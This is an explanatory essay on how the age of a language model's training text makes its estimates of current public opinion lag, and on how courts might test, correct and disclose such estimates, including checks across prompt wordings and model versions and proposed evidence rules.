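Labeling a model with its training cutoff is easy, because developers usually publish the date. A judge who uses the model can then allow for the time since the cutoff, but not for the age of the training text. Suppose support for a view rises by 2 points a year and the training text is 5 years old on average at the cutoff. Six months after the cutoff, a judge who relies on the label will allow for 1 point of error, when the real figure is 11. A better label would also give the effective cutoff for several subjects and the average age of the text, which developers do not publish. Even then, the judge would need to know which way opinion had moved.

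Avoiding subjects on which opinion is changing quickly would deal with both causes, since a lag does no harm where opinion has stayed the same. But identifying those subjects takes recent surveys, and a judge who had them would have less use for the model. Asking the model doesn't help, because it learned about recent trends from the same training text. New laws, new official guidance and conflicting judgments are rough warning signs. France's new definition of rape, for example, should make a French judge wary of asking an older model about consent. But small changes in everyday habits, such as people taking a little more care about visiting relatives when they have a cough, don't lead to new laws.

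A subject can also be risky after attitudes have settled. In an earlier invented example, approval jumped from 40% to 60% a year before the cutoff, and the model's estimate was 43%. If approval then stayed at 60%, the subject would look safe, but the estimate would still be 17 points too low. Judges would do better to avoid subjects where opinion has moved a lot in the past decade, although that would rule out many of the questions they most want help with.

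Retraining adds text from after the old cutoff, but the older text usually stays in the corpus. If the text in a corpus is 5 years old on average at the cutoff, it is 6 years old on average a year later. If the developer then adds enough of the past year's writing to make up a tenth of the new corpus, the average age falls only to about 5.5 years, which reduces the lag by about half a year. To bring the average down to 3 years, the past year's writing would have to make up more than half of the new corpus.

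Developers can also give recent text extra influence by using it late in training, which moved the year implied by OLMo 2's verb tenses. But a model trained this way would also follow short-lived peaks in opinion, such as the 2024 peak in opposition to immigration. Courts cannot make any of these changes to a commercial model and can only choose a newer version.

### Naming the date in the question

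Adding "as of December 2026" to a question is easy and might reduce the influence of older text, but it can't supply opinions from after the cutoff. Dated prompts helped Llama 2 with factual questions, but models that write as people from the distant past tend to exaggerate how different those people were.

A judge could test the method by also asking the model about several past years. If its estimates for 2016, 2020 and 2024 match surveys from those years, its estimate for 2026 deserves more trust. The match means less if the model has memorised the survey results, which it can't have done for a question no pollster has asked.

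Extending a trend past the cutoff to correct for the lag is riskier. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose by about 1.7 points a year until 2022, when it reached 71%. Continuing that trend gives 78% for 2026, but Gallup found 65%. The extrapolated figure is 13 points too high, while the 2022 figure is only 6 points too high.

### Adding surveys and search results

Putting a current survey in the prompt can help with both causes of lag. If the survey asked exactly what the court wants to know, the judge doesn't need the model. A model may be useful when the survey asked a similar question, such as whether people should stay away from work with a cough, but the case is about a visit to a care home. Without another survey, it is hard to check how well the model applies the answers to the new situation.

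In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two cheaper checks: whether a model's simulated answers are logically consistent, and whether they fit what people with a stake in the results expect. They tested nine models on opinions relevant to content moderation and fact-checking, using descriptions of the people to imitate, examples in the prompt, and further training. No model passed the full assessment with any of these methods. The check against expectations can also miss a lag, because an out-of-date model will pass if the people judging it are out of date too.

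Web search gives a model text from after its cutoff, but search results are not a representative sample of opinion. They mix old pages with new ones, and people with strong views write more of the pages. In the tests during the 2024 American election campaign, models with web access were not consistently better at predicting polls than models without it. Judge Newsom saw the training cutoff as a protection against planted text. Search removes that protection, because a litigant can publish a helpful web page the week before a hearing.

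Instead of putting a survey into the prompt, a court could average its result with the model's answer. Arbel recommends treating a model's output as a Bayesian prior, which is a starting estimate that new evidence revises. How much weight the prior deserves depends on how accurate the model has been on similar questions. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, the model is worth roughly as much as a random survey of this size:

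*equivalent number of respondents = 0.25 ÷ (typical error)²*

A model with a typical error of 10 points is about as accurate as a survey of 25 people. If the model estimates approval at 43% and a fresh survey of 100 people finds 57%, the combined estimate is (25 × 43 + 100 × 57) ÷ 125, or about 54%. This assumes that the model's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A lag pushes the errors in one direction, so a judge who suspects a lag should give the model even less weight.

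### Tuning a model on dated text

Researchers can also train an existing model further on text from a known period. In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) did this with 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020, a period that includes the first Covid-19 lockdown. For each of the 35 weeks, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's output while leaving the original model intact.

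Researchers attached one adapter at a time to Llama 3 and gave the model questions from the pollster YouGov, including one about people's mood over the past week. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answers with YouGov's surveys of about 2,000 adults. For several emotions, the model's estimates rose and fell closely with the survey results.

The design is a good way to study a lag because only the adapter's training text changes from week to week. But a close correlation shows only that two series move together. A model that put fear 20 points too low every week would still correlate perfectly with the surveys. Llama 3's own training text also covered the pandemic, so the experiment doesn't show that an adapter can update a model beyond its cutoff. People also tweet far more about their moods than about the precautions they take when visiting relatives.

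Tuning a model on dated survey answers, as Kim and Lee did, can fill gaps between survey years, but they did not test whether it can forecast opinion. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren suggest tuning models on the practices of a particular industry, but warn that tuning is never neutral. For instance, a model tuned on a trade association's manuals would learn what the association recommends, which may be stricter than what most firms do.

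### Models that follow changing values

Some researchers want training methods that keep up with moral change in general. *ProgressGym* (2024), an early set of tests by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, used nine centuries of text and 18 models further trained on it. The tests cover tracking changing values, predicting the next change, and managing the feedback between people's values and a model's. The historical models started out as modern ones, so they were not free of later ideas. The tests also move in steps of a century, which is far too long for a court concerned with the past five years.

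In the later equations by Tomašev and colleagues, doubling the assistant's default learning rate would cut a person's lag from 40 simulation steps to 30. Even if the assistant learned instantly, the lag would be 20 steps, the same as with no assistant.

Another proposal is for AI systems to look up a community's norms rather than rely on what they learned in training. Citizens' panels or digital juries would publish standards and examples, answer queries from AI systems about new situations, and revise their rulings as views changed. AI systems could then use current rulings even if their training text was old.

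This makes more sense for an AI agent that runs a business than for a court. Courts help decide what a community accepts, so if a model learned what counts as careful from their rulings, a judge who asked it what the public thinks would get back the views of earlier judges. A new panel would avoid this circularity but take time and money to run. Its members might also change their minds as they deliberated, so their ruling could differ from what most people think.

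### How much an answer depends on wording

Two versions of a model can give different answers for reasons unrelated to public opinion, so anyone measuring a lag needs to know how much answers vary for those reasons. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how wording affects models' answers to legal questions. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, each with a definition from the policy and a description of the loss, and asked about every dispute in nine ways. In the simplest, they asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the options, added the word "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

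The wording should not have affected the conclusion, but only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same conclusion all nine times. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, the conclusions were unanimous in only 33% of cases.

Most of these models were small or had undergone little post-training, so the results are weaker evidence about current commercial models. GPT-4, the most heavily trained of the 15, reached the same conclusion in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 disputes. Purushothama and colleagues also cite a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers were fairly stable across wordings when it reasoned first, but still did not match human judgments well.

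A stable answer can therefore be wrong for reasons other than lag. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water". Only 17% of people thought it covered the paint damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured saying that it did. Lag doesn't explain this error, because public opinion on whether paint counts as water has presumably not changed.

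### A check for one legal question

Suppose a court wants to know whether people now consider it careless to visit a care home with a slight cough and no mask. A workable check would have four steps:

1. Survey about 400 randomly chosen adults, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points.
2. Ask two or more versions of a model from the same developer, with cutoffs as far apart as possible, what percentage of people would call the visit careless. Switch off web search.
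3. Repeat the question in several wordings chosen in advance, running each one many times.
4. For each wording, subtract the older version's estimate from the newer one's. Then compare the average gap with how much the gaps vary.

The table shows invented results for six wordings. All the estimates are for the share of people who would call the visit careless.

| Wording | Older version | Newer version | Gap in points |
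|---|---|---|---|
| Was the visit careless? | 44% | 52% | 8 |
| The same, with the answer options reversed | 38% | 49% | 11 |
| Was the visit reasonable? (answers reversed to match) | 57% | 55% | −2 |
| Do you agree that the visit was careless? | 50% | 58% | 8 |
| Would a careful person have stayed away? | 41% | 50% | 9 |
| The first question, with a longer story | 46% | 54% | 8 |
| Average | 46% | 53% | 7 |

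Changing the wording moves the older version's estimate by as much as 19 points, while the average gap between versions is 7 points. Someone who chose a different wording for each version could report anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 20. Comparing the versions using the same wording for both removes much of this variation. The average gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the two versions probably do differ.

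Changes in post-training could still cause a gap between versions, so the court should add a few control questions on topics where surveys show that opinion has not changed.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both versions match the survey | No sign of a lag on this question |
| The newer version is closer to the survey, and the versions agree on the control questions | A lag, which may also affect the newer version |
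| Both versions miss the survey by a similar amount | A lasting skew, or older text that both versions learned from |
| The gap changes greatly with the wording | The models are too unstable for this question |

Comparing versions with similar cutoffs will seldom reveal a lag. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 have stated cutoffs 16 months apart. If opinion moves by 2 points a year, their estimates should differ by less than 3 points, and by even less if both were trained mostly on the same older text. Six wordings would be too few to detect so small a gap. With 24 wordings that varied as much, the margin of error would fall to about 2 points.

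The check is most useful for a group of similar questions, such as what precautions people expect from visitors to hospitals and care homes. Surveys on a few of these questions could show whether courts can reasonably consult models about the rest. A public body could run the checks once and publish the results for every court.

### Disclosure and testing in court

The opposing side can test a model's answer only if it knows how the answer was obtained. Arbel proposes that courts disclose the model, the prompt and any persona, so that the parties can reply with results from other models or prompts. To look for a lag, they would also need the exact version, its training cutoff, the date of the query and whether web search was on. They should also see every prompt that the court or the other side tried, including the ones it discarded. Purushothama and colleagues warn that users can otherwise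 engage in "prompt shopping", changing the wording until they get the answer they want.

American federal courts have considered a rule on AI evidence but have not adopted it. Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output that a party offers without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the rule, reported in May that the comments were mixed. It had already revised the proposal and planned to study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

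The revised draft would usually require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would require reasonable notice to the other side. It requires "sufficient facts or data" but does not mention cutoffs or prompts. A lawyer could argue that text written before a norm changed is not sufficient evidence of the present norm.

But the draft covers only evidence that a party offers, so it would not apply to a judge who consults a chatbot on their own initiative, as Newsom and Deahl did. It also exempts facts that a court may accept without proof, including generally known facts. Common knowledge about dogs in hot cars might fall under that exemption.

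The states have not agreed on a solution either, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin reports in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A witness might similarly tell a jury that a chatbot had called the defendant's conduct unreasonable, without knowing how old the chatbot's training text was.

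Arbel suggests that judges who use models borrow from Rule 706, a federal rule that lets a court appoint its own expert witness. The expert must share the findings with both sides, and either side may question the expert before and during the trial. When a judge uses a model, both sides could likewise challenge the choice of version and the wording of the prompt, and propose alternatives.

A model can't testify under oath about why it gave an answer, and its explanation may not describe what caused the answer. The closest lawyers can come to cross-examination is to change one detail at a time and run the question again. For example, they could change the year of the visit, or compare answers from an older and a newer version of the model.

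These tests require continued access to the model. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren note that closed commercial models are hard to scrutinise because developers do not disclose their training data, while open models are more transparent but may perform less well. An appeal may come two or three years after the trial, when the commercial version the judge consulted may no longer exist. A court that relies on such a model should therefore keep the complete prompts and answers, and run the same questions on an open-weight model that the parties can still test on appeal.
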